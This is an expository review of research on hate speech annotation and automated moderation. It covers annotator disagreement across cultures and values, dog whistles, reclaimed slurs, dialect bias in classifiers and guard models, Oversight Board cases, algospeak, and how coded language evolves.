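
All four groups answered "I don't know" least often on posts from their own country. Australians were about three times as likely as South Africans to give that answer on a South African post. The real gaps are probably larger, because the instructions encouraged annotators to choose "hate" or "non-hate" and warned that Lee and colleagues might reject the work of anyone who repeatedly answered "I don't know".

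Dog whistles are harder still, because the literal meaning makes sense to annotators who miss the coded one, so they have no reason to say they don't know. One post in the study was a joke that insults Black people without mentioning them, and it works only if the reader knows that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Four countries labelled it hate, but South Africa, where 77% of the annotators were Black, did not. Nobody asked the South Africans why, but they were more likely unfamiliar with Harlem than indifferent to racism.

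The results from D3CODE are another reason to distrust people's own reports of whether they understood a comment. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People in the Sinosphere probably didn't understand English internet comments better than Americans did. Fluent readers may be better at noticing that they have missed something, or readers elsewhere may be less willing to admit it.

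The obvious experiment is to give the same posts to two groups of annotators and explain the references to only one. None of the cross-national studies did this, but two older experiments came close. Pavlopoulos and colleagues, in *Toxicity Detection* (2020), showed some annotators only the Wikipedia comment they had to label, and showed others the discussion title and the preceding comment as well. In one test, about 5% of comments received the opposite label when annotators saw this context. Sap, Card and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was likely to be in African American English.

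Neither experiment involved dog whistles. A preceding comment seldom explains a code, so 5% is probably a poor guide to how much a good explanation would help. The best evidence comes from a language model, Llama 3.3, which, as described earlier, correctly defined about twice as many of the Incels forum's slang terms when it had example posts and a description of the forum. People would presumably benefit too, though nobody has shown by how much.

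Context can also mislead annotators. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied how 637 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images alongside the prompts that produced them. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, and the image looked like a man covered in blood. Annotators gave "violent" as a reason 28 times and "not harmful" four times. One commented that the description "states it is supposed to be paint not blood". The prompts came from deliberate attempts to make a generator produce harmful images, so the innocent description may well have been a disguise. Annotators need to know what the words mean to other people, and the writer's explanation may not help them learn this.

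### When annotators have different values

People can understand a post the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, then asked them about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were ordinary posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no hostility. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each.

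For the prejudiced posts in the first study, these were the correlations between annotators' beliefs and how racist they rated the posts:

| Belief or attitude | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.44 |

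These are large effects for this kind of research. Race mattered less. On average, Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. A company that balanced its annotators by race but not by belief would still see much of the disagreement.

In the second study, beliefs were less closely related to ratings of the prejudiced posts. In the first study, conservative or racially resentful views correlated only very weakly (below 0.1) with rating posts in African American English as racist. The second study found somewhat stronger links, including for posts with a slur that Black speakers often reclaim. Black and white annotators in the first study did not differ in how offensive they found the dialect.

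Several of the prejudiced posts were insinuations without a slur or threat. One read, "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Readers have to supply the idea that Black people do get benefits for being Black. This fits Khoo's theory that coded appeals work through what listeners already believe. Annotators who accept the unstated idea may see the post as a fair complaint, so the people most open to a coded appeal may be the least likely to label it hostile.

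Sap and colleagues then compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective API's scores. For the prejudiced posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who held less racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues called this analysis a pilot. It suggests that a classifier can reflect some annotators' views more than others', but it is weak evidence about which views Perspective reflected.

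D3CODE included a questionnaire about moral values, such as loyalty, equality and purity. When Davani and colleagues grouped raters by their answers instead of by region, agreement was 0.18 in one of the six groups, higher than in any region, and 0.07 in another, lower than in any region. Raters with similar moral values therefore sometimes agree more than raters from the same region, but not always.

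### The line between hate and offence

Disagreement about values should be greatest where people have to decide how bad something is. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested this with HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, they disagreed about 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hате speech or merely offensive.

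That distinction matters when a platform deletes hate speech but allows rudeness. It was also hard for classifiers. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of the language model BERT. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the share of annotators who chose each label. The third predicted the labels of 106 individual annotators and averaged the predictions.

| | Majority labels | Shares of labels | Individual annotators |
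|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when annotators disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Difference, in points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate or offence | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Some of the 22-point fall was unavoidable. The "correct" answer for a disputed post was usually decided by a two-to-one vote, so replacing a single annotator could have reversed it. No model can reliably predict a label that depends so much on which annotators were chosen. The confidence figures are more worrying. The model trained on majority labels was on average 71% confident in its wrong answers about hate and offence, so a platform that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

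The annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. When two annotators disagreed about hate or offence, both had highlighted, on average, 59% of the words that either had highlighted. The overlap was about the same when they agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators mostly noticed the same things but had different thresholds for hate or offence.

That is a good argument against carelessness but a weaker one against missing knowledge. Someone might know that a word is an insult without knowing that it refers to an ethnic group. They would highlight the same word as a better-informed annotator but choose "offensive" instead of "hate speech". Something like this may have happened in the five-country study, where a post with a British slur for Travellers was labelled as hate in every country except Australia. The analysis also leaves out any coded post that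 all three annotators missed, because they agreed on it.

### When the instructions are unclear

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish disagreements caused by mistakes in carrying out a task from those caused by ambiguous rules or real differences in values. Better training can fix mistakes, such as judging a user's question when the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. An ambiguous rule, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't mention quotations, needs rewriting. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view to follow. These categories overlap, because clarifying the rule about quotations also means deciding how much quotation to tolerate.

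To tell the causes apart, Oesterling and colleagues used each annotator's past labels to estimate the rules that person seemed to follow. Their method identifies which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, are present in a text, then finds the ones that lead a particular annotator to answer "unsafe". It predicted over 80% of the labels when they tested it on language models acting as annotators. But if the list of concepts doesn't include the hidden meaning of coded language, the method can't distinguish an annotator who missed the code from one who understood it and didn't mind.

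Asking annotators more specific questions can reduce disagreement. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, wanted to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in German TikTok comments. In a first trial, annotators answered a single general question, and agreement was only 0.175 (Fleiss' kappa). The researchers then split the task in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement on the final label was 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha) in a trial with 200 comments and 0.43 in the main study.

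The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two measures aren't identical and Hakimi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one version or the other. The separate questions did make it easier to locate the remaining disagreement. Alpha was 0.57 to 0.59 for what a comment referred to, but only 0.43 to 0.49 for whether it was negative.

Instructions also need to specify whose reaction matters. In the image study, people rated how harmful they found each picture and how harmful others would find it, and they consistently gave higher ratings for others. An annotator who isn't Jewish could truthfully say that a post about "cosmopolitans" does them no harm and still expect it to frighten a Jewish reader. If the question is only "Is this harmful?", each annotator has to choose which of those answers to give.

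Giving raters a definition may help less than companies expect. Davani and colleagues gave half of the D3CODE raters a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half use their own, but they don't report whether the definition made any difference. It described profanity and fighting words aimed at a person or group, so a rater who followed it closely could have decided that most dog whistles didn't qualify.

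### Alternatives to majority vote

One alternative is to train the classifier to predict how annotators' answers would be distributed. If two out of three choose "hate" and one chooses "offensive", it learns to give those labels 67% and 33%. In the HateXplain test, this barely changed accuracy on disputed posts, though it made the model somewhat less confident when it was wrong. The platform would still have to decide the smallest share of objections it would act on, and it couldn't tell from that share alone whether those annotators had recognised a code or misread the question.

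Another option is to model each annotator separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) found that this matched or beat ordinary methods on seven subjective tasks, and that the model's uncertainty corresponded better to real disagreement between people. On HateXplain, however, accuracy fell on disputed posts, perhaps because averaging the 106 predictions outweighed the minority again. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators who tended to agree and modelled the groups instead. This did better than majority labels or individual models, and needed less computation than training one model per annotator. Grouping might not help much with a rare code, because people who know the code may differ about everything else and end up in different groups.

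A developer can also choose explicitly whose views should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how every annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, evenly divided among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly picks annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result, or use different juries for different subjects, such as more religious jurors for comments about religion.

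Eighteen moderators of online communities tried the system. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset would have supplied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model, and overall ratings with an average error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41.

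The smaller errors show that the system represents the chosen people more accurately, but the 14% doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. That depends on whether the moderators chose the right juries. A moderator with bad intentions could fill a jury with people who share their prejudices. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the person using it, but argue that choosing a jury explicitly is still better than making that choice without noticing.

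Juries also need the right knowledge, and a diverse group may not have it. Suppose that 80% of the people a code targets know it, along with 5% of everyone else. With three annotators and a majority vote, the chance of recognising the code is:

| Annotators from the targeted group | Chance that the majority recognises the code |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One | 8% |
| Two | 66% |
| All three | 90% |

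Adding one well-informed annotator hardly helps if the other two can outvote them. The company would do better to send any post with a single objection to someone who knows the subject, although many of those posts would be false alarms.

Companies can instead use experts from the start. In the part of DICES with 350 conversations, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all cases, and the reverse happened in 4%, so using expert labels would produce a stricter system. But the experts wrote the company's guidelines for raters, and they may have noticed technical violations, such as a chatbot promoting a brand, that an ordinary person wouldn't consider unsafe. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the crowd misunderstood a third of the conversations.

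The majority vote of a group of crowdworkers is sometimes good enough. An expert who relabelled 120 of the German TikTok comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, for a kappa of 0.73, compared with an average of only 0.47 between pairs of crowdworkers. The majority vote seems to have cancelled out individual mistakes, as it should when most annotators have the knowledge the task requires. All the crowdworkers were proficient in German, and hostility to immigrants in comments on political parties' videos is often easy to recognise.

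Language models are a cheaper source of labels than human annotators. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on nearly 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. This worked only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the human annotators. But a model can't yet replace annotators from a particular culture. In the five-country study, GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%, and telling it to judge whether a post was hateful in Singapore didn't help. Saakyan and colleagues had two newer but small models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, imitate raters from their four groups of countries. On D3CODE, neither consistently did better than labeling everything unsafe.

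Models the researchers trained to find posts on which cultures might disagree did slightly better. The best had an F1 of 0.72, while flagging every post would have scored 0.67. Such models might save some effort in choosing which posts to show to a more varied group of people, but they would miss many of the posts on which cultures disagree.

For coded language, annotators from the targeted group often have the most relevant knowledge. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting them, but warn that they would spend all day reading abuse about themselves. They say the work should at least be voluntary and well paid, with clear warnings and mental health support. There is also no obvious way to decide who represents a community, and its members don't always agree, particularly about reclaimed slurs.

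Knowing a code isn't enough either, since a white supremacist would recognise white supremacist codes better than almost anyone but might label them all harmless. A company could therefore separate the question of what a post means from whether it breaks the rules, as the German study did. People with the relevant background would first explain the meaning, with evidence that others can check. Annotators would then read the explanation and judge whether the post breaks the rules. A single expert could answer the first question, but answers to the second would still vary with the annotators' values, so the company would have to decide whose judgement to use.

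## When the targeted group uses the words itself

Annotators who don't know a code miss hostile posts that use it. The opposite error is to flag a post that looks hateful to an outsider but isn't. This error often affects the people hate speech rules are supposed to protect, because they may use a slur among friends, quote abuse they have received, or repeat a hateful claim to answer it.

The error starts with the training examples. Suppose 1,000 training posts contain a certain slur, and annotators labelled 900 of them hateful. A classifier that used only the word itself would score every post containing it at about 0.9. On a page run by the targeted group, where perhaps 50 of 1,000 uses are hostile, it would flag all 1,000, 950 of them wrongly. Real classifiers also use the surrounding words, but their training data contains few friendly uses of slurs.

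*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) illustrates the problem with sentences from HateCheck, a public test for hate speech detectors. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an insult. In 2021 HateCheck's makers tested four systems, two of them commercial moderation services, which correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Training data contains plenty of friendly swearing, so the systems had learned that a swear word alone is little evidence of hate.

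### Dialect and drag slang

A classifier can make the same mistake about a dialect, even when a post contains no slur. In 2019, Sap, Card and colleagues found that common hate speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxic labels. According to Sabadin and colleagues, classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

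In 2021 Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer. Many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which build closeness and help people cope with real hostility. The scorer gave these insults high toxicity scores, as it would real abuse.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether telling a model about the speaker would help it detect harmful speech. They swapped different slurs for LGBTQ+ people into 109 tweets by non-binary users. Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged each version twice, as if written by a member of the targeted group and as if written by an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful when imagining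 a member as the writer, and 82.4% when imagining an outsider.

The gap is partly built into the instructions. Most of the criteria for harm, including using a slur as an insult, counted only if an outsider wrote the post. The models received the same definition, however, and still did badly on posts by members. These are their precision figures:

| | No information about the author | Told the author is a member, with four worked examples |
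|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 31% |
| LLaMA 2 | 19% | 40% |
| Mistral | 24% | 32% |

GPT-3.5's initial precision was little better than the roughly 16% that a system would get by flagging every post. Telling the models that the author was a member, without the examples, helped only slightly. With the examples, Mistral's precision rose, but it found only 28% of the harmful posts, down from 65%.

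Some posts made it obvious that the author belonged to the group, for instance by saying "some of us". Few of these posts were harmful, but no model had a precision above 19% on them under any prompt. The models relied heavily on which slur a post contained, though this hardly affected the annotators' judgements. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that an older classifier had rated highly toxic, so the results probably overstate how often the models would fail on ordinary posts.

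### Whether newer models still do it

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 are now very old. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including three recent guard models, which are safety classifiers for chatbots. The harmless sentences in the table include reclaimed slurs, swearing, ordinary mentions of minority groups and replies to hate speech. The implicit hate is hostile but contains no slurs or explicit insults. These are the results for English:

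| | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% |

The larger Qwen3Guard made far fewer mistakes of both kinds than the keyword list, but it still flagged a quarter of the harmless sentences. The small version flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the replies to hate speech. PolyGuard's errors come partly from its threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence, it scores the hateful one higher 87% of the time, so a higher threshold would avoid many false positives but miss more hate.

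Guard models are built to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, so Sabadin and colleagues used them outside their intended task. They didn't test the largest commercial models, which might do better. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that builds safety systems, but anyone can repeat the experiment with the same public sentences and open models.

The recent evidence on African American English is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in the dialect, and they often gave higher scores to versions in the English associated with white Americans. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models favoured standard English continuations even after a passage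 in the dialect. Grammar such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly.

Both studies suggest that newer models still treat the dialect differently from other English, though neither measured whether a current moderation model flags more posts written in it. One reason may be that classifiers are also used to filter language models' training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which toxicity and quality filters disproportionately removed African American English from training data, leaving it in at most 0.18% of documents. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested a filter of this kind on queer slang. Reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but some drag slang with African American and Latin American roots, such as "throw shade", could score just as high. A biased filter can therefore remove the examples of friendly use that the next model would need to avoid the same bias.

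### Repeating hate in order to answer it

Counter-speech, which challenges hateful or false claims, often has to repeat them. For example, someone might write that "the charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Philosophers would say this sentence mentions the claim without using it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with replies by human experts. Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, GPT-3.5 flagged 11%, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. The test was small, so the differences between the classifiers are uncertain. Mistaking quoted words for the speaker's own contributed to the errors. Across replies to hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of those where it had made this mistake and 5% of the rest. Prompts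 that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced the errors.

This is easier to fix than reclaimed slurs, since the evidence is usually in the post and the platform doesn't need to know who wrote it. But real replies may be harder than those in the test, because people often leave out quotation marks or answer sarcastically.

### Disagreement within the group

Asking members of the targeted group seems the natural way to get better labels for reclaimed slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested how much those members agree with each other. Black annotators labelled uses of the n-word, LGBTQIA+ annotators the f-word (a slur for gay men), and women the b-word. The researchers recruited all 21 annotators through professional networks for these groups in AI research. Six to nine people labelled the 100 posts for each word,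 and most of the posts came from Twitter.

The annotators said whether each post was derogatory, whom the slur targeted and whether the use was reclaimed. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing the author did not. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. The last two rows give the average gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported:

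| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether a post is derogatory | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on reporting, author a member | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting, author an outsider | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gap from Perspective, author a member | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Gap from Perspective, author an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Agreement was low for every question. Alpha can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the alpha of −0.06 doesn't by itself show that Black annotators were divided over outsiders who use the n-word. But the annotators clearly disagreed about reclamation. When they had to choose between two kinds of reclaimed use and "neither", they were unanimous on only 3% to 7% of the posts, and their unanimous answer was almost always "neither".

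Some of the disagreement came from missing information. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Other posts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette.

Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed more personal differences. One transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged mainly to gay men who aren't transgender. Another said the spelling of the n-word matters because the "-er" ending suggests more malice than the "-a" ending. Two people could therefore belong to the same group, understand a post the same way and still want different things done about it.

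Perspective, the only moderation tool in the comparison, came closest to the annotators on the b-word, which is now common in mainstream speech. It scored every post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher. Those scores were close to what the annotators wanted if an outsider had written the posts, but far too high if the author was Black. Perspective receives only the text, so it can't score the same post differently depending on who wrote it.

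The study was small, and the annotators, who mostly came from AI research, had no training for the task. They never saw a post's thread or its author's profile, so it is unclear how much they would have agreed if they had. Agreement was much higher in the study by Dorn and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.80 for posts by group members, but their definition ruled out most reasons for calling such posts harmful. A platform can get consistent labels by writing a stricter definition, but in doing so, it settles a question on which members of the group disagree.

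### Five reviews of an Arabic post

Human moderators make this error too, even when the user explains the purpose of the post. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture that, in November 2021, posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men. In the caption, the user wrote in Arabic and English that they did not condone the insults and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Meta's rules allowed people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, and to quote hate speech in order to condemn it.

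Five moderators reviewed the post, all fluent in Arabic:

1. Someone reported it for nudity, and the first moderator left it up.
2. Someone else reported it as sexual solicitation, and the second moderator removed it as hate speech.
3. The author appealed, and the third moderator restored it.
4. Another user reported it as hate speech, and the fourth moderator removed it again.
5. The author appealed again, and the fifth moderator upheld the removal.

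Meta restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to look at it. The company couldn't explain the mistakes because it didn't require moderators to record their reasons. Its guidance for moderators was in English, and the Oversight Board recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects they used. In its later decision *Heritage of Pride*, the Board said that Meta had taken no further action on this recommendation.

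Similar mistakes have continued. In April 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a Brazilian series of images about the love stories of older lesbians (*Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*). Two images contained a slur that the author said lesbians like her were reclaiming, but Meta had removed a different image without one. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) acknowledges five more wrongful removals, including a drag performer's self-description in Greek and an Indian video about a Dalit revolutionary. These cases can't show how common the mistake is, because the Board chooses which appeals to hear. The Board has asked Meta for accuracy figures that would help answer that question, but Meta had not yet supplied them.

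Meta told the Board that it now relies more on user reports, and less on automatic detection, to find hateful conduct. This should reduce classifier mistakes, but it may do little to help accounts like the Arabic one, whose owner said that homophobic trolls reported its posts in large numbers. Meta removed that account's post twice, both times after users reported it.

### Avoiding words that may not be penalised

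Experiences like these help explain why people use algospeak. Someone who wants to talk about a friend's suicide, sexual health or childhood abuse may write "unalive" or "seggs" to keep the post from disappearing. Chance and colleagues mention altered spellings as one way marginalised communities can protect their posts from automated filters.

The fear is justified for slurs. Meta keeps lists of slurs for different markets, and in the Board's cases, moderators removed harmless posts because of words on those lists. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary words such as "suicide" and "sex", and the big platforms deny suppressing posts over particular words. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees lost access to Facebook Marketplace and blamed the word "trans" in their profile, but the loss of access may have had another cause.

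A platform might also restrict a video about suicide for its content, such as a description of a method. The person who posted it could mistake this for a penalty for using the word. A fair test would need many pairs of videos from comparable accounts, identical except that only one video in each pair uses the plain word.

Even someone who doubts that the penalty exists may have good reason to avoid the word. Suppose a video maker thinks there is a 10% chance that saying "suicide" would halve the audience. The expected loss is 5% of viewers, so a substitute is worth using if it confuses or puts off fewer than that. A platform's denial would change the decision only if it greatly lowered the video maker's estimate, and people who have had posts removed without explanation may not believe the denial.

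The substitutes do have drawbacks. People who search for help using the plain word may not find a post that uses a substitute, and older viewers may not understand it. A classifier that learned to treat disguised spelling as a sign of bad intent would also flag people who disguised a word only because they feared it would flag them.

### Inferring who is speaking

If the same slur is acceptable from a member of the targeted group and abusive from an outsider, a platform could try to work out which one wrote it. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which nineteen teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in tweets. For Italian and Spanish, the competition compared systems that used only the tweet with systems that also used the author's profile description, and teams could enter one of each.

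Ferrando and colleagues expected the profiles to help, but macro-F1 fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Many profiles contained only things like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which added noise.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 guess from each tweet and profile whether the author showed signs of belonging to or supporting the LGBTQ+ community, then trained part of their system on those guesses. The system did no better than one without them. In the Italian data, DeepSeek labeled 430 authors this way, but only 207 tweets used a term in a reclaimed way. Even if those 430 authors wrote every reclaimed use, more than half of their tweets would still have used the term in some other way, such as a neutral mention.

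A better guess about identity would therefore still leave much of the problem unsolved. People can use a slur against other members of their own group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) accounts for this by instructing language models to assume that the author is a member and then decide whether the use is derogatory. Readers can also react differently. Someone who has often had a slur shouted at them may find it painful to read, whoever wrote it, and the group members whom Chance and colleagues consulted disagreed about which posts to report.

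Inferring identity also requires a platform to collect or guess some of the most sensitive facts about its users. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a record that someone is probably gay could put them in danger if the authorities obtained it. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it supports surveillance. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and used their labels only to train the system.

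Asking users to declare their identity would avoid the guessing, but harassers could lie. If a rainbow flag in a profile let someone use slurs freely, people who wanted to abuse gay users would add one. A gay teenager who hadn't told their family would have to disclose it or lose the exemption.

### Reading the conversation instead

A moderator can often tell how a slur is being used without knowing who wrote it, for example whether a reply thanks a friend for a compliment or tells a stranger to leave. Chance and colleagues found some support for this. When annotators considered a post derogatory, their decision about reporting it didn't depend much on whether they imagined the writer as a member of the targeted group or an outsider. The samples were too small for these results to be statistically significant.

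*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) provides the best evidence that conversation matters. Annotators classified Reddit comments as hate speech, counter-speech or neutral, with or without the preceding comment. Seeing the preceding comment changed people's judgement of most comments, and classifiers also did significantly better with it. The effect on people's judgement was far larger than the 5% that Pavlopoulos and colleagues found for Wikipedia comments. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues included counter-speech as a category, which is hard to recognise without seeing the comment it answers.

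*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) cites a gain of up to 5.5 points in macro-F1 when classifiers of Spanish hate speech could use the thread or topic. Neither that research, which concerned hate speech during the pandemic, nor the work by Yu and colleagues focused on reclaimed slurs. The case for giving classifiers the conversation is therefore strong for counter-speech but only plausible for reclaimed slurs, where a direct comparison of classifiers with and without it would be more convincing.

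Reviewers also have to see the context and use it. In another case about a series of images, the Oversight Board found that the first reviewer could see only the image that Meta's software had flagged. Meta's policy experts reversed the decision after viewing the whole series. The moderators of the Arabic post had a caption that stated its purpose, but three of them still ruled against it. Showing reviewers the full post and the comment it answers is a simple improvement, but they also need clear guidance on when a slur is allowed.

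Some posts will remain ambiguous because they start a conversation or because the replies don't help. Reading more of a conversation can also invade people's privacy, as Sabadin and colleagues point out. This is a small concern for public threads, which anyone can already read, and reading them is much less intrusive than keeping a record of who is gay. The concern is greater for private messages, because checking the context of every slur would require reading a lot of ordinary conversation between friends.

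## How codes change and how fast classifiers fall behind

A classifier can learn a code from well-informed annotators and still go out of date, because people change the words they use, what they mean by them and whom they attack. Researchers have measured how classifiers' scores change over months and years. But nobody seems to have measured how long a typical code lasts, so claims about how far moderation lags are partly guesswork.

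### From invention to exposure

A code starts when somebody gives a word or picture a hidden meaning, but it is useless until other people learn it, which they often do in public. In January 2025 the Daily Mail posted a TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration, and by 26 January the video had 131,000 comments. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe report that some commenters posted far-right codes and others explained how to use them correctly. Explanations like these help a code spread, but outsiders can read them too.

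Once outsiders understand a code, speakers lose much of their deniability. They may drop the code or keep using it as an open insult. The word may also go back to its ordinary use, especially if most people never knew the hidden meaning. Users of one forum can abandon a code while users of another are still learning it.

The best-measured case of exposure is "Willie Horton", the name of the prisoner in George H. W. Bush's 1988 campaign advertisement. Mendelsohn and colleagues identified the members of Congress who mentioned him in speeches and placed them on a standard liberal-to-conservative scale based on their votes. In 1988 the speakers who named Horton were, on average, extremely conservative. After critics called the advertisement racist, the average moved quickly in the liberal direction. Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name no longer worked as a dog whistle.

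That is probably right, though the scale measures who said the name, not how listeners reacted. Liberals presumably mentioned Horton to condemn the advertisement, which would move the average even if the name still worked as a code for some conservatives. The name was also unusually easy to expose as one because it referred to one man and one campaign.

Dog whistles that also have an ordinary meaning are harder to date. The average speaker who mentions "property rights" has become more conservative since the 1960s, while the same change for "welfare reform" began only in the 1990s. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the phrases became dog whistles at different times. But their search also counted literal uses, so growing conservative interest in property law would produce the same trend.

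### How moderation changes the words

In September 2016, white supremacists began replacing the names of groups with names of companies and products, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. They called this Operation Google, after the company whose Conversation AI project was developing software to detect abuse. A filter couldn't block "Google" without also deleting many ordinary posts. Perspective API, which grew out of Conversation AI, didn't launch until 2017, so people were changing their words before the software was in general use.

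Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected about a month of tweets containing the code words, starting on 23 September, the reported date of first use. They kept about 250,000 in English. Hateful tweets peaked around 4 October, so the code had spread widely on Twitter in less than two weeks. The paper links the peak to the second presidential debate, but that was on 9 October. The vice-presidential debate was on 4 October, though a single peak is weak evidence of a link with either.

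They also trained a simple classifier on 1,999 tweets they had labelled by hand. In testing, it caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets (83%) and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 others (25%). Nearby words and symbols helped, including alt-right hashtags and antisemitic triple parentheses. A platform that knew the words could therefore have built a rough detector within weeks. But if 2% of tweets containing the words had been hateful, only about 6% of its flags would have been correct.

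Magu and colleagues checked the accounts that used the code most and found no new code words. They expected replacements to appear gradually. Their data covers only a few weeks, so it can't show how long the original words stayed in use.

The spelling changes on Instagram took much longer. In 2012 Instagram banned some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began to alter the spelling. For a 2016 study, Chancellor and colleagues collected 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They identified 17 restricted tags and 672 altered versions, an average of about 40 per tag.

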